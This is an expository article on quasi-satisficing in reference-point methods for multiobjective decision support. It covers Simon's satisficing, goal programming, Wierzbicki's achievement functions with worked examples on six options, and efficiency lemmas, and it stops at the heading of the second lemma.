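# Quasi-satisficing in reference-point methods: decision rules that keep improving past the aspiration

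## Aspiration levels, satisficing and Pareto efficiency

Reference-point methods help people choose among options when measures of success conflict, as the profit of paper mills and the income of forest owners do when a country plans the use of its forests. For each measure, the user sets an aspiration level that he or she would be content to reach. A computer then searches a model of the possible options and returns one. If no option reaches all the aspiration levels, the method gets as close to them as it can. If an option can exceed them, the method keeps improving until no measure can get better without another getting worse. It acts like a satisficer (someone who looks for a good enough option rather than the best one) below the aspiration levels and like an optimiser above them. Andrzej Wierzbicki, the Polish systems scientist behind much of this work, named this combination quasi-satisficing,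 a term that makes sense only in light of Herbert Simon's account of how people decide.

### Simon's satisficer

Traditional economic theory assumed that a chooser knows the alternatives, can work out the consequences of each, and can rank all the consequences on one scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people perform these calculations in situations of any complexity. He described a simpler procedure, using the sale of a house as one example. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both acceptable, and the second is plainly better, but Simon pointed out that the seller may never see them side by side. Offers arrive one after another, and the seller must take or refuse each before the next appears, so the natural rule is to take the first acceptable offer.

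Similarly, a chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also mates. Simon tried the idea on two middle-game positions, where eight moves by each side allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations. Looking for a clearly good move rather than the best one reduced the number of continuations to examine to fewer than a hundred.

In an appendix, Simon derived how a perfectly informed seller would set the aspiration level. Each day's acceptance price would equal the price the seller could expect to get later if the house went unsold that day. This calculation requires nearly complete knowledge of the probabilities of all future offers. An ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced this idea to the psychologist Kurt Lewin and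 others, who had studied how aspirations change with experience. Aspirations rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. He defined satisficing as ending the search as soon as an alternative meets the current aspiration level, and choosing that alternative.

A higher price would still benefit Simon's house seller, who stops searching because further search takes effort and because it is too hard to work out whether that effort would be worthwhile. The case for stopping therefore depends a good deal on circumstances. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than sixty years of research and found that satisficing usually does worse than optimising under risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities, but can do very well under uncertainty, where the chooser does not. There is less reason to stop early when a computer can easily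 search a whole planning model than there was for Simon's seller.

Simon also dealt with choices that have no single scale. Someone comparing two jobs looks at salary, climate, prestige and the pleasantness of the work, and may have no common unit for them. Under his rule, the person sets a separate aspiration level for each component and accepts an alternative only if it reaches every one. A reference-point method takes a list of such levels as its input.

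### Domination, efficiency and the reference point

An objective is a measured quantity by which the user judges options, and more of it is better unless the text says otherwise. An attainable outcome is a list of objective values that some available option produces. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good in every objective and strictly better in at least one. An attainable outcome is Pareto-efficient, or efficient for short, if no other attainable outcome dominates it, which means that no objective can improve without another getting worse. The term is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who laid the foundations of the subject in 1896.

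Six options with two objectives are enough to show how all this works.

| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Dominated by | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | B, C, F | no |
| B | 6 | 6 | none | yes |
| C | 4 | 7 | none | yes |
| D | 8 | 3 | none | yes |
| E | 2 | 9 | none | yes |
| F | 6 | 5 | B | no |

B dominates A by two points in each objective. It also dominates F, which ties with it at 6 in objective 1 but scores one point lower in objective 2. Nothing dominates D, which has the highest value in objective 1, or E, which has the highest in objective 2. Nothing dominates C either, because the only other option with at least 7 in objective 2 is E, which has only 2 in objective 1. B is also undominated, because no other option has at least 6 in both objectives.

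F is weakly efficient because no option beats it in both objectives at once. It is still not good enough to recommend, since B equals its 6 in one objective and is a point better in the other. A careless method can return such outcomes, and according to Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, they occur often in practical models.

Efficiency rules out only A and F. E is as efficient as B, but a user who cares at all about the first objective may find E useless. Choosing among B, C, D and E requires information about what the user wants, which these methods get from the reference point. The reference point, q̄, lists the aspiration level for each objective. It is attainable if some option meets or exceeds it in every objective, and the surplus is the amount by which options can exceed it. In the table, (4,4) is attainable with surplus, (6,6)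 is attainable without surplus, and (7,7) is unattainable.

With aspirations at (4,4), Simon's satisficer would accept whichever of A, B, C or F came up first, even though two of the four are dominated. It would choose B only if B came up before the other three.

### Goal programming

Goal programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper proposed in 1961, treats the aspiration levels as a target and picks the attainable outcome closest to it. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, set out the usual form. Each objective has one variable for the shortfall from its goal and another for the overshoot, and the program minimises a weighted sum of these deviations. Other versions minimise the largest weighted deviation or handle the goals in order of priority. With goals at (4,4) and equal weights, A has a total deviation of 0, C and F have 3 each, and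 B has 4, so goal programming returns A.

Goal programming returns A even though B is better in both objectives, because it minimizes distance from the goals. Once an objective passes its goal, further improvement increases that distance and so counts as an error. Setting unreachable goals does not necessarily help. No option in the table meets (7,5), but F misses it by one point in total and B by two, so goal programming returns F, which B dominates. Ogryczak and Lahoda built a linear example with the same defect. Both objectives are minimized, the goals are 0 and 3, and the first goal is unreachable. Goal programming can return (1,3), which meets the second goal exactly, even though (1,2) is feasible and better in the second objective.

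Wierzbicki saw two solutions. Milan Zeleny's is to allow only goals so ambitious that the defect cannot arise. But people like setting goals because they can set realistic ones, which this solution prevents. Wierzbicki's own solution lets the user name any levels and replaces the distance with an achievement function, a score that keeps rising after an outcome passes the aspiration. With the reference point (4,4), B scores highest on a standard function of this kind.

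Goal programming matches Simon's satisficing less closely than Wierzbicki thought. He took it to be the mathematical form of satisficing, and much of the later literature follows him. Simon's house seller is delighted with $25,000, whereas a goal programme with a target of $15,000 and a positive weight on overshooting would penalise that offer. When nothing meets the aspirations, Simon has them fall, or has the search widen to alternatives not yet considered, and he does not mention minimising a distance. So "like a satisficer below the aspiration" describes Wierzbicki's model of satisficing better than it describes Simon's text. Simon also thought people stop because of what they cannot know or compute. Wierzbicki thought the likeliest explanation was a certain human laziness, in which case software that keeps improving only does work its user would have skipped.

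### Origins at IIASA

The methods took shape at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, near Vienna, where Wierzbicki led the group working on systems and decisions. In a 1998 account, he dated the start of the research to 1980. But in *Reference Point Approaches and Objective Ranking*, a retrospective, Wierzbicki (2007) describes almost thirty years of development and cites a 1977 paper. Some of the mathematics is older still, since he credited one of its basic lemmas to a 1975 conference paper.

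The practical motive is clearest in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization* (Wierzbicki, 1979). Analysts of the time questioned decision makers about their preferences, often pair by pair, or asked them for weights for the importance of each objective. Wierzbicki suspected that a senior official faced with many such questions would send the analyst away. He also did not believe that people think in weights. When he went shopping, he knew he needed milk, sugar, bread and a shirt for his son, and if money was left over he might add a toy and a gardening tool. He wrote that he was thinking in goals, and "if they are attainable, I might want to improve them."

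Weights also have a technical weakness. A method that multiplies each objective by a positive weight and picks the option with the largest sum can never pick option C, even though C is efficient. Compared with B, C gives up two points of the first objective for one of the second, so it wins only if the second weight is more than double the first. Compared with E, it gives up two points of the second objective for two of the first, so it wins only if the first weight is larger than the second. No pair of positive weights satisfies both conditions. A user who wants C can get it from a reference-point method by asking for (4,7).

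The intended users worked with planning models, which are systems of equations and inequalities that describe what an economy or an industry could do over some years. Linear planning models tend to produce extreme plans. Wierzbicki, exaggerating a little, described an "optimal" plan that invests the whole national product for two years and then consumes all of it for three. Modellers usually responded by adding minimum levels of consumption and investment as hard constraints, but if they set those minimums too high, no plan satisfied them. An aspiration level is softer than a hard constraint because the method still gives an answer when the level is unattainable.

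Wierzbicki's *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (1980) turned this into a working routine and tied it explicitly to the literature on satisficing. The user first sees how high each objective can go on its own, and then states a reference point. The program returns an efficient outcome. It then finds one more outcome per objective by shifting the reference point in that objective by the distance between the reference point and the first outcome. These extra outcomes give the user a broad picture of what is possible when the aspirations lie far from any efficient outcome, because the shifts are then large, and a detailed picture of the neighbourhood when the aspirations lie close to one. The user accepts one of the proposals or changes the aspirations and tries again.

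Industrial planners took up the method quickly. Dobrowolski, Kopytowski and colleagues used IIASA's method and software in planning for Poland's chemical industry, under an agreement signed in June 1980 (*Generating Efficient Alternatives for Development in the Chemical Industry*). Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980) reported tests on a model of Finland's forests and wood-processing firms in *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*. Because the price of raw wood divides income between forestry and industry, they tracked industrial profit and forestry income in each of ten periods, giving twenty objectives.

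Their results show both parts of the claim. When every aspiration was set at zero, which was easy to reach, the program's plan exceeded all twenty by the same amount, 2.7 on the model's scale. When the team raised the aspirations to about 90 per cent of an efficient plan, it exceeded them all by 0.4. When the aspirations were out of reach, the plan fell short by 0.8 in every objective except the first period's industrial profit, which came slightly closer.

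The even spread depended partly on the settings. When Kallio and colleagues raised one coefficient in the scoring function from 20 to 25 and left the aspirations at zero, forestry income spiked at the end of the plan. With the coefficient at 100, the minimum gain across objectives had dropped from 2.7 to 1.2. The team chose the reference points for these trials, so the figures are evidence about the software but not about how planners would have used it. They do show that when a user asks for a modest level and gets a surplus, the scoring function determines how to divide the surplus, because the user has not specified it.

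## How an achievement function scores an option

An achievement function compares an option's objective values with the user's reference point and gives the option a single number. The method returns the option with the highest number. The function first gives each objective a partial score for how far its value lies above or below the aspiration level. It then combines the partial scores, mainly by taking the lowest one.

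### The prototype

In the simplest version, the partial score is the difference qᵢ − q̄ᵢ between the value of objective i and its aspiration level. It is negative for a shortfall and positive for a surplus. The prototype that Wierzbicki gave in 1998 takes the lowest difference and adds a small multiple, ε, of the sum of all the differences:

σ(q, q̄) = min(qᵢ − q̄ᵢ) + ε Σ(qᵢ − q̄ᵢ)

Suppose the user asks for (7,7) and ε is 0.01. Option B, at (6,6), is one point short in each objective. The lowest difference is −1 and the sum of the differences is −2, so B scores −1 + 0.01 × (−2) = −1.02. The table lists the scores of all six options for this reference point and for (5,4), which B and F both meet.

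| Option | Outcome | Differences from (7,7) | Score | Differences from (5,4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4,4) | −3, −3 | −3.06 | −1, 0 | −1.01 |
| B | (6,6) | −1, −1 | −1.02 | 1, 2 | 1.03 |
| C | (4,7) | −3, 0 | −3.03 | −1, 3 | −0.98 |
| D | (8,3) | 1, −4 | −4.03 | 3, −1 | −0.98 |
| E | (2,9) | −5, 2 | −5.03 | −3, 5 | −2.98 |
| F | (6,5) | −1, −2 | −2.03 | 1, 1 | 1.02 |

B scores highest both times. With aspirations at (7,7), D exceeds one aspiration, but its score depends almost entirely on its shortfall of 4 in the other objective. Ogryczak (2010), in *Ordered weighted enhancement of preference modeling in the reference point method*, likens this to the principle of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. Taking the minimum also lets the method reach option C, which no set of positive weights can select. With aspirations at (4,7),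 C scores 0 and B scores −0.99.

In the prototype, a point gained just below the aspiration level adds as much to the partial score as a point gained just above it. Raising every aspiration by the same amount lowers every option's score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. A user who asks for (7,7), which no option can reach, gets B, and so does a user who asks for (5,5), which B exceeds. The computer does the same maximisation in both cases, so "satisficing below, optimising above" describes only how the result looks to the user. The reference point matters mainly because it fixes how much of one objective the user wants relative to another.

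### Why the function needs the sum

Against (5,4), B and F both have a lowest difference of 1, so the minimum alone ties them even though B dominates F. The sum separates them because B has a total surplus of 3 and F has 2, which gives scores of 1.03 and 1.02.

*On goal programming formulations of the reference point method* (Ogryczak, 2001) points out that large problems usually have several solutions with the same best minimum, and that a typical solver returns one of them more or less at random. At least one of the tied solutions is efficient, but others may not be. Wierzbicki complained that a Matlab toolbox offered the plain minimum without warning users of this risk.

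*On Bivariate Achievement Scalarizing Functions* (de Castro, 2025) proves that no continuous function can both break the ties and give positive scores to exactly the outcomes that beat the aspirations in every objective. Take an outcome that equals the reference point in one objective and exceeds it in the other. Both this outcome and the reference point lie on the boundary of the set of outcomes that beat the reference point everywhere, so continuity forces both to score zero. But a function that rewards every improvement has to score the outcome higher, because it is better than the reference point in one objective and no worse in the other.

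Adding the sum resolves the conflict in favour of rewarding every improvement. On a graph with the two objectives as axes, the outcomes with a positive minimum fill the quadrant above and to the right of the reference point. The sum widens this right angle slightly, so a few outcomes that fall slightly short in one objective but far exceed the aspiration in the other also score above zero.

### The trade-offs that ε permits

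The size of ε determines how far the angle opens. Suppose that an efficient outcome lies exactly at the reference point and so scores 0. A rival option gives up an amount L in one objective and gains an amount G in another. Its score is

−L + ε(G − L),

which is positive only if G/L is greater than 1 + 1/ε. This threshold is the bound M. With ε = 0.01, M is 101, so the rival wins only if it offers more than 101 points for each point lost. In a worked example by de Castro, ε is 1/4 and M is 5. Option C keeps its place against B at the reference point (4,7) as long as M is more than 2, since B offers two points of the first objective for one of the second. That holds for any ε below 1.

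The method can therefore return only the efficient outcomes at which no exchange better than M to 1 is available, which Wierzbicki calls properly efficient with a prior bound. He regarded this as the most practical notion of efficiency, since people usually do not mind losing a small percentage of one objective if others improve considerably.

However, the function can rank an option that misses an aspiration above one that meets both. Suppose we add a seventh option, G, at (120,5), and the user asks for (6,6). B meets both aspirations exactly and scores 0. G misses the second by one point but exceeds the first by 114, so it scores −1 + 0.01 × 113 = 0.13, and the method returns G. Many users would be pleased with G, but a user who needed at least 6 on the second objective for safety would not.

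Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1988), in *Aspiration Based Decision Analysis and Support Part I*, built both attitudes into the function when they derived it. They first assumed that the user prefers any outcome that meets all the aspirations to any outcome that misses one. They noticed that a pure minimum ignores a surplus, however large, as long as some other objective falls short. They thought most people would accept some compensation, so they added an assumption allowing it, which produced the sum. Option G shows that the two assumptions cannot both hold in every case. Ogryczak (2010) says that the version with ε respects the priority of the aspirations only approximately.

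Users who want strict priority can let ε shrink to zero. The rule then finds the options with the highest minimum and chooses the one with the largest sum among them. With aspirations at (6,6), it returns B however much G offers in the first objective. It can also reach every efficient outcome, including those with very steep trade-offs, but it no longer gives a single number that measures how well an option does.

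In both versions, the sum can also let an objective change the choice even though every option scores the same on it. Ogryczak demonstrates this with six objectives in *Reference Point Method with Lexicographic Min-Ordering of Individual Achievements*. Partial scores are 0 at a required level and 1 at the aspiration. Every option scores 0.3 on the sixth objective. One option scores 1.0 on each of the other five, while five rivals each score 1.2 on four of them and 0.3 on the remaining one. All the options have a minimum of 0.3, so the sum decides, and the rivals win by 5.4 to 5.3. If the user deletes the sixth objective, the first option wins because its minimum is 1.0 and the rivals' is still 0.3.

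Ogryczak's remedy is to compare the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on. The option with five scores of 1.0 then wins whether or not the sixth objective is included. His 2010 paper gets a similar effect with a single formula that weights scores by rank, with 0.5 for the lowest, 0.25 for the next, and so on down to 0.02 for the highest. With two objectives, none of this makes a difference, because when the lowest scores are equal, comparing the sums ranks the options the same way as comparing the second-lowest scores.

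### Putting the objectives on one scale

The prototype subtracts and compares raw numbers, which makes sense only if the objectives share a unit. Suppose someone records the second objective in tenths, so that all its values become ten times as large and the aspiration (7,7) becomes (7,70). B is now 1 short in the first objective and 10 short in the second, and scores −10.11. C, which meets the second aspiration exactly, still scores −3.03. The method now returns C, although only the unit of the second objective has changed.

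To prevent this, the software first estimates the range of each objective. The upper end is the best value the objective can reach when maximised alone, and these values together form the utopia point. The lower end is the objective's worst value among efficient outcomes, and these values form the nadir point. For the six original options, the utopia point is (8,9) and the nadir point is (2,3).

The nadir point is hard to compute in large models. A common shortcut is to take the worst value of each objective across the runs used to find the utopia point, each of which maximises one objective. This is exact for two objectives but can underestimate the range for more, so Wierzbicki suggests widening it somewhat arbitrarily.

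Dividing each difference by the range removes the unit. Another common choice divides by the distance from the aspiration to the upper end of the range, uᵢ:

(qᵢ − q̄ᵢ) / (uᵢ − q̄ᵢ)

This also removes the unit, and it makes the weight of each objective depend on the user's aspirations. If a user asks for (7,4), B wins narrowly in the unscaled prototype, with −0.99 to D's −1.00. In the scaled version, the first aspiration is one point below the maximum of 8 and the second is five points below the maximum of 9, so a point of the first objective counts for as much as five points of the second. D now beats B, with about −0.19 to about −1.01. By asking for nearly all of the first objective and less than half of what is possible in the second, the user has in effect said that the first matters more. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki considered this an advantage because it lets users steer the result more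 easily. The scaling also means that raising all the aspirations by the same amount can now change the choice.

The formula is undefined when an aspiration reaches the top of the range, because the denominator becomes zero. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki therefore had the software reduce excessive aspirations to just inside the limit, and advised telling the user that it does so.

The scaled function has a second reading, since

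(qᵢ − q̄ᵢ) / (uᵢ − q̄ᵢ) = 1 − (uᵢ − qᵢ) / (uᵢ − q̄ᵢ).

Wierzbicki showed that maximizing the lowest score is equivalent to minimizing the largest weighted distance from the upper end. In 1983, Ralph Steuer and Eng-Ung Choo had already developed a method that minimizes this distance. The aspirations can therefore be seen as a convenient way to set the weights.

### Reservation levels and the slope above the aspiration

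People often have two levels in mind for an objective, one they would like and another they can hardly do without. The second is the reservation level, rᵢ, which the option should meet if at all possible. With both levels available, the partial score can bend. The version in Ogryczak's 2010 paper has three straight pieces:

- below the reservation level: γ(qᵢ − rᵢ) / (q̄ᵢ − rᵢ)
- between the two levels: (qᵢ − rᵢ) / (q̄ᵢ − rᵢ)
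- above the aspiration level: 1 + α(qᵢ − q̄ᵢ) / (q̄ᵢ − rᵢ)

The score is 0 at the reservation level and 1 at the aspiration level. The coefficient γ is greater than 1, so the score falls quickly as an outcome drops below the reservation level. The overachievement slope α lies between 0 and 1, so the score keeps rising above the aspiration level, but more slowly.

Wierzbicki combines the partial scores as before and divides by 1 + kε, where k is the number of objectives, so an outcome exactly at the aspirations scores 1. The next table uses reservation levels of (3,3), aspirations of (5,5), α = 0.1, γ = 2 and ε = 0.01.

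| Option | Outcome | Partial scores | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4,4) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | (6,6) | 1.05, 1.05 | 1.05 |
| C | (4,7) | 0.50, 1.10 | 0.51 |
| D | (8,3) | 1.15, 0.00 | 0.01 |
| E | (2,9) | −1.00, 1.20 | −0.98 |
| F | (6,5) | 1.05, 1.00 | 1.00 |

These scores are easier to interpret than the prototype's. They show that A lies halfway between what the user requires and what the user wants, and that E fails a requirement.

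Among options that meet every aspiration, the size of α does not affect the ranking, as long as α is positive and the same for every objective. Each of their partial scores is 1 plus α times a scaled surplus, so changing α from 0.5 to 0.001 shrinks all the differences between these options in proportion and cannot reverse any of them. The surplus stops counting only at α = 0, which Lewandowski and Wierzbicki identified with strict satisficing.

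α does matter when comparing a surplus with a shortfall. Ogryczak's 2001 paper gives an example with three objectives. One outcome misses the first aspiration by 1 and meets the other two. Another misses the first and second by 1 each and exceeds the third by 10. He argues that someone who takes aspirations seriously should prefer the first outcome, but the reference point method does not guarantee it. With equal slopes above and below the aspirations and ε = 0.01, the first outcome scores −1.01 and the second −0.92. If a point of surplus counts for a tenth of a point of shortfall, they tie, and with any smaller α the first outcome wins. Ogryczak also offers a version that avoids trading surplus against shortfall by working through four steps in strict order: reduce the worst shortfall, reduce the total shortfall, raise the smallest surplus, and raise the total surplus.

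The slopes also change what M means, because M limits trade-offs between partial scores, not between the objectives themselves. With ε = 0.01, offsetting a one-point loss in one partial score takes a gain of more than 101 points in another. If the loss is below the aspiration, where the slope is 1, and the gain is above it, where the slope is 0.1, the gain has to exceed 1,010 units of the scaled objective. A low α therefore protects the aspirations better than ε alone would suggest.

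### Why the slopes have to fall

Wierzbicki and his colleagues designed the method for planning models, which are often linear, and linear programmes are among the easiest large problems for a computer to solve. The achievement function is not linear, because it takes a minimum and its partial scores have corners. It can still become part of a linear programme if the partial scores are concave, which for a function made of straight pieces means that the slope never increases from left to right.

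A concave piecewise linear function equals the lowest of its straight lines at every point. The partial score is therefore the smallest of γt, t and 1 + α(t − 1), where t = (qᵢ − rᵢ)/(q̄ᵢ − rᵢ) is 0 at the reservation level and 1 at the aspiration. The smallest is γt below the reservation level, t between the two levels, and 1 + α(t − 1) above the aspiration.

The programme uses a variable zᵢ for each partial score and another variable, z, for the minimum. It maximises

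z + ε Σzᵢ

subject to the model's own constraints, to z ≤ zᵢ for every objective, and to zᵢ being no greater than any of its three lines. Since larger values of z and zᵢ are better, the maximisation pushes each one up until it meets the lowest limit, and there it equals the score it stands for. The additions are small. For twenty objectives, as in the Finnish forest model, they come to 21 variables and 80 inequalities.

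This would fail if the slope rose at the aspiration. Above the aspiration, the lowest line would then be the flatter one, extended, so the programme would score any surplus too low. The analyst would have to add variables that can only be 0 or 1 to indicate which piece applies, and problems with such variables can take far longer to solve.

Ogryczak compares the three-piece score with the membership function used in fuzzy-set methods, which gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a value satisfies the user. The membership function is 0 below the reservation level and 1 above the aspiration. It needs the 0-or-1 variables because its slope rises from zero at the reservation level. The flat part at the top doesn't require them, because the slope falls there. The three-piece score equals the membership function between the two levels but keeps sloping beyond them in both directions. This makes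 it easier to compute and lets it separate options that the fuzzy method scores equally.

Concavity limits the coefficients. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki defined their slopes by the scores at the ends of the range: a partial score is 1 + β at the top, where β plays the role of α, and −γ at the bottom. For a committee judging a short list of options, they suggest β = γ = 1, which gives a convenient scale of −1 at the bottom, 0 at the reservation level, 1 at the aspiration and 2 at the top. In a planning model, these values can break concavity. If an objective ranges from 2 to 8, with the reservation level at 3 and the aspiration at 7, the score rises by a quarter of a point per unit between the two levels but by a whole point per unit above the aspiration. To prevent this for nearly any levels the user might choose, they recommend a β of at most 0.01 and a γ of at least 100. The very small credit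 for surplus in such systems is therefore partly due to the solver's requirements, as well as to any view of how much people care about exceeding their aspirations.

For nonlinear models, algorithms for smooth functions are more reliable than those that have to handle corners. So analysts can again add variables and constraints, or replace the minimum with a smooth approximation that raises each gap to a power, averages the results and takes the root. Higher powers give a closer approximation, but very high powers make the problem numerically unstable. Wierzbicki found powers between 4 and 8 sufficient.

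### Other ways to build the function

The earliest achievement functions treated the two sides of the aspiration differently. In his 1980 paper, Wierzbicki began with a consumer who has a threshold of subsistence. When consumption is above the threshold in every respect, the consumer maximises an ordinary utility function. If any need goes unmet, the score is a penalty proportional to the distance from meeting all needs, and surpluses elsewhere do not affect it.

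For linear models he recommended a simpler function, the smaller of two quantities:

min{ ρ min(qᵢ − q̄ᵢ), Σ(qᵢ − q̄ᵢ) }

Here ρ is at least as large as the number of objectives. If any objective falls short, ρ times the minimum is the smaller quantity, so only the worst shortfall determines the score. If all the aspirations are met, which quantity is smaller depends on ρ. When ρ equals the number of objectives, the sum can never be smaller than ρ times the minimum, so the worst objective still determines the score. With a larger ρ, the sum can be smaller and determine the score instead. For example, one plan might exceed its two aspirations by 3 and 3, and another by 2 and 8. At ρ = 2 they score 6 and 4, so the even plan ranks higher, but at ρ = 10 they score 6 and 10, so the uneven plan does.

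This fits the Finnish forest results, in which the surplus was no longer spread evenly once the coefficient exceeded the number of objectives.

When aspirations are out of reach, the function has the same weakness as the plain minimum. With aspirations of (7,6), B is one point short only in the first objective and F is one point short in both, yet both options score −ρ. Later versions of the function in DIDAS, the family of decision-support programs that grew out of the work at IIASA, added a small sum term to break such ties.

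Another 1980 function takes the distance between the outcome and the reference point and subtracts a penalty for any shortfall. Once an outcome meets all the aspirations, its score rises with distance, which is the reverse of goal programming. The choice of distance measure can then change which option ranks first. With aspirations at (4,4) and a heavy penalty, straight-line distance puts C first, because C, with surpluses of 0 and 3, is 3 units from the reference point, while B, with surpluses of 2 and 2, is only 2.83 units away. Adding up the surpluses instead puts B first, by 4 to 3.

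Wierzbicki regarded choices like these as secondary because the user can always move the reference point to get a different outcome. He was content to let the optimisation specialist choose the distance measure and the penalty, and make "his own guesses how to allocate a possible surplus". That is reasonable if the user keeps adjusting the aspirations, but a user who accepts the first proposal also accepts the specialist's guesses.

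Wilppu, Mäkelä and Nikulin (2017), in *New Two-Slope Parameterized Achievement Scalarizing Functions for Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization*, introduced a family of functions with a parameter that sets how many of the worst partial scores to add. Adding only one gives the minimum, and adding all of them gives the sum. In Ogryczak's six-objective example, a parameter of 1 leaves a tie, any value from 2 to 5 selects the option with five scores of 1.0, and only the full sum selects its rivals.

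The same family uses one set of weights when the reference point is attainable and another when it is not, so the user doesn't need to know in advance whether it is attainable. In *On New Scalarization Techniques in Multiobjective Optimization*, Nikulin, Mäkelä and Wilppu present the parameter as a systematic way to produce several proposals from the same aspirations. Their functions always produce outcomes that are at least weakly efficient, and they can reach every weakly efficient outcome.

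## What the method returns when the aspiration is out of reach, just reachable or exceeded

Wierzbicki claims that a reference-point method returns an outcome close to the aspirations if no option reaches them, an outcome equal to them if an efficient one matches them exactly, and a better outcome if an option can exceed them. In 1998, he called this "coming close or better" and added that the closeness or improvement should be in some sense uniform across the objectives. The six options show all three cases, and two short lemmas from 1980 prove most of the claim.

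### The three cases on the six options

The scores come from the prototype function with ε = 0.01. As before, a user who asks for (7,7) gets B, which scores −1.02 and falls one point short in each objective. The next table shows the results for a user who asks for (4,7) and one who asks for (4,4).

| Option | Outcome | Score against (4,7) | Score against (4,4) | Largest deviation from (4,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
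| A | (4,4) | −3.03 | 0.00 | 0 |
| B | (6,6) | −0.99 | 2.04 | 2 |
| C | (4,7) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 3 |
| D | (8,3) | −4.00 | −0.97 | 4 |
| E | (2,9) | −2.00 | −1.97 | 5 |
| F | (6,5) | −2.00 | 1.03 | 2 |

The user who asks for (4,7) gets C, which matches the request and scores 0. For the user who asks for (4,4), A also matches the request and scores 0, but the method returns B, which scores 2.04 because it is two points better than A in each objective.

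Every option scores 3.06 more against (4,4) than against (7,7). In *Equivalent reference points in Multiobjective Programming*, Luque, Lopez-Agudo and Marcenaro-Gutierrez (2014) proved the general rule that, with k objectives on a common scale, lowering every aspiration by c raises every score by c(1 + kε), which is 3 × 1.02 here. Dividing the top score by 1.02 therefore gives the amount by which the user would have to move both aspirations to bring that score to zero. This is one point down from (7,7) or two points up from (4,4), and both moves lead to (6,6).

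By the same rule, requests for (3,6), (4,7) and (5,8) all return C, with scores of 1.02, 0 and −1.02. Someone who sees only that the method chose C cannot tell whether the user got more or less than they asked for.

In *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression*, Barbati and Greco (2026) inferred reference points from a ranking and found that very different points could fit it. In their example, a simulated user ranks four selections of items whose values on three objectives lie between 16 and 27. One fitting reference point is about (1.7, 1.3, 0), which all four selections exceed by a wide margin. Another is about (25, 24.6, 22.2), which no selection can reach because the third objective cannot go above 22. Both points produce the same ranking of all possible selections, so Barbati and Greco treat an inferred reference point as one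 representative of a family.

### Why a distance stops at the aspiration

Goal programming also returns B for the aspiration (7,7), because B is the nearest option, and C for (4,7), because C is at distance zero. For (4,4), it returns A, as in the first example of goal programming. The search stops there because A's distance is zero and no option can be closer. B counts as two points away, as far as an outcome of (2,2) would be.

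The two formulas are nearly the same. One common distance is the largest deviation in either direction:

max |q̄ᵢ − qᵢ|

The main part of the achievement function is

min(qᵢ − q̄ᵢ) = −max(q̄ᵢ − qᵢ).

The difference is the absolute-value bars, apart from a change of sign that only turns minimising into maximising. Luque, Ruiz and colleagues note in *On the Use of the Lp Distance in Reference Point-based Approaches* that removing the bars ends the penalty on objectives that improve on their aspirations.

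If the aspirations stay at (4,4) while a plan improves steadily from (2,2) to (6,6), its distance from them falls from 2 to 0 at the halfway point and then rises back to 2. Its score rises throughout, from −2.04 through 0 to 2.04. The score has no built-in upper limit, so the method stops improving only when no better plan is available.

Wierzbicki wrote that his method and goal programming "almost" coincide when the aspirations are out of reach or just reachable. He needed the qualifier because goal programming can pick a dominated option even then, as when it returned F for the unreachable goals (7,5). For the same goals, the prototype returns B, which scores −1.00 against −1.01 for the next-best option.

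### The properties behind the proofs

To prove the claim for any set of options, in 1980 Wierzbicki set out the properties that an achievement function needs. Some of them concern comparisons between two outcomes:

- An order-preserving function never gives an outcome a lower score than another outcome if it is at least as good in every objective.
- A strictly order-preserving function gives the higher score to an outcome that is better in every objective.
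- A strongly order-preserving function gives the higher score to any outcome that dominates the other.

The plain minimum is strictly but not strongly order-preserving, because it can give B and F the same value. Adding the sum makes it strongly order-preserving, because a dominating outcome has a larger sum and a minimum at least as high.

With an order-representing function, an outcome scores zero or more exactly when it meets every aspiration. The plain minimum is order-representing. With an order-approximating function, every outcome that meets the aspirations scores zero or more, but so do some that fall just short of at least one aspiration. The prototype is order-approximating, because a large enough surplus can offset a small shortfall.

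Economists usually assume that a utility function is order-preserving. Wierzbicki distinguishes an achievement function from a utility function by the link between the score and the aspirations.

### Lemma 1: every maximum is efficient

**Lemma 1.** If a function is strongly order-preserving, any attainable outcome with the highest score is efficient. If the function is only strictly order-preserving, any such outcome is at least weakly efficient.

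Suppose an outcome has the highest score but is not efficient. Then some attainable outcome dominates it. A strongly order-preserving function gives the dominating outcome a higher score, which contradicts the assumption. If the function is only strictly order-preserving, the contradiction arises only when the dominating outcome is better in every objective, so the argument proves only weak efficiency.

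Wierzbicki called this result well known, credited it to the economist Gérard Debreu's 1959 book *Theory of Value* and gave no proof. None of the lemma's conditions involve the aspirations, so it holds wherever the user sets them, which is why the method improves past (4,4). B, C and F all dominate A, so A can never have the highest score, even if the user's aspirations match A exactly.

When several outcomes tie for the highest score under a strictly order-preserving function, some of them may be dominated. Helfrich, Herzel and colleagues (2023), in *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, prove that at least one of the tied outcomes is efficient. An outcome that dominates a top-scoring one cannot score lower, so it also ties for the top score. A unique top scorer is therefore always efficient.

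A finite list of options always has a highest score, but a model with infinitely many options may not, as when an objective gets ever closer to 10 without reaching it. Wierzbicki therefore considered only the attainable outcomes that meet some chosen reference point. If these form a nonempty, closed and bounded set, a continuous score reaches a maximum on it. He used this to prove that at least a weakly efficient outcome exists.

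### Lemma 2: the method returns an efficient reference point

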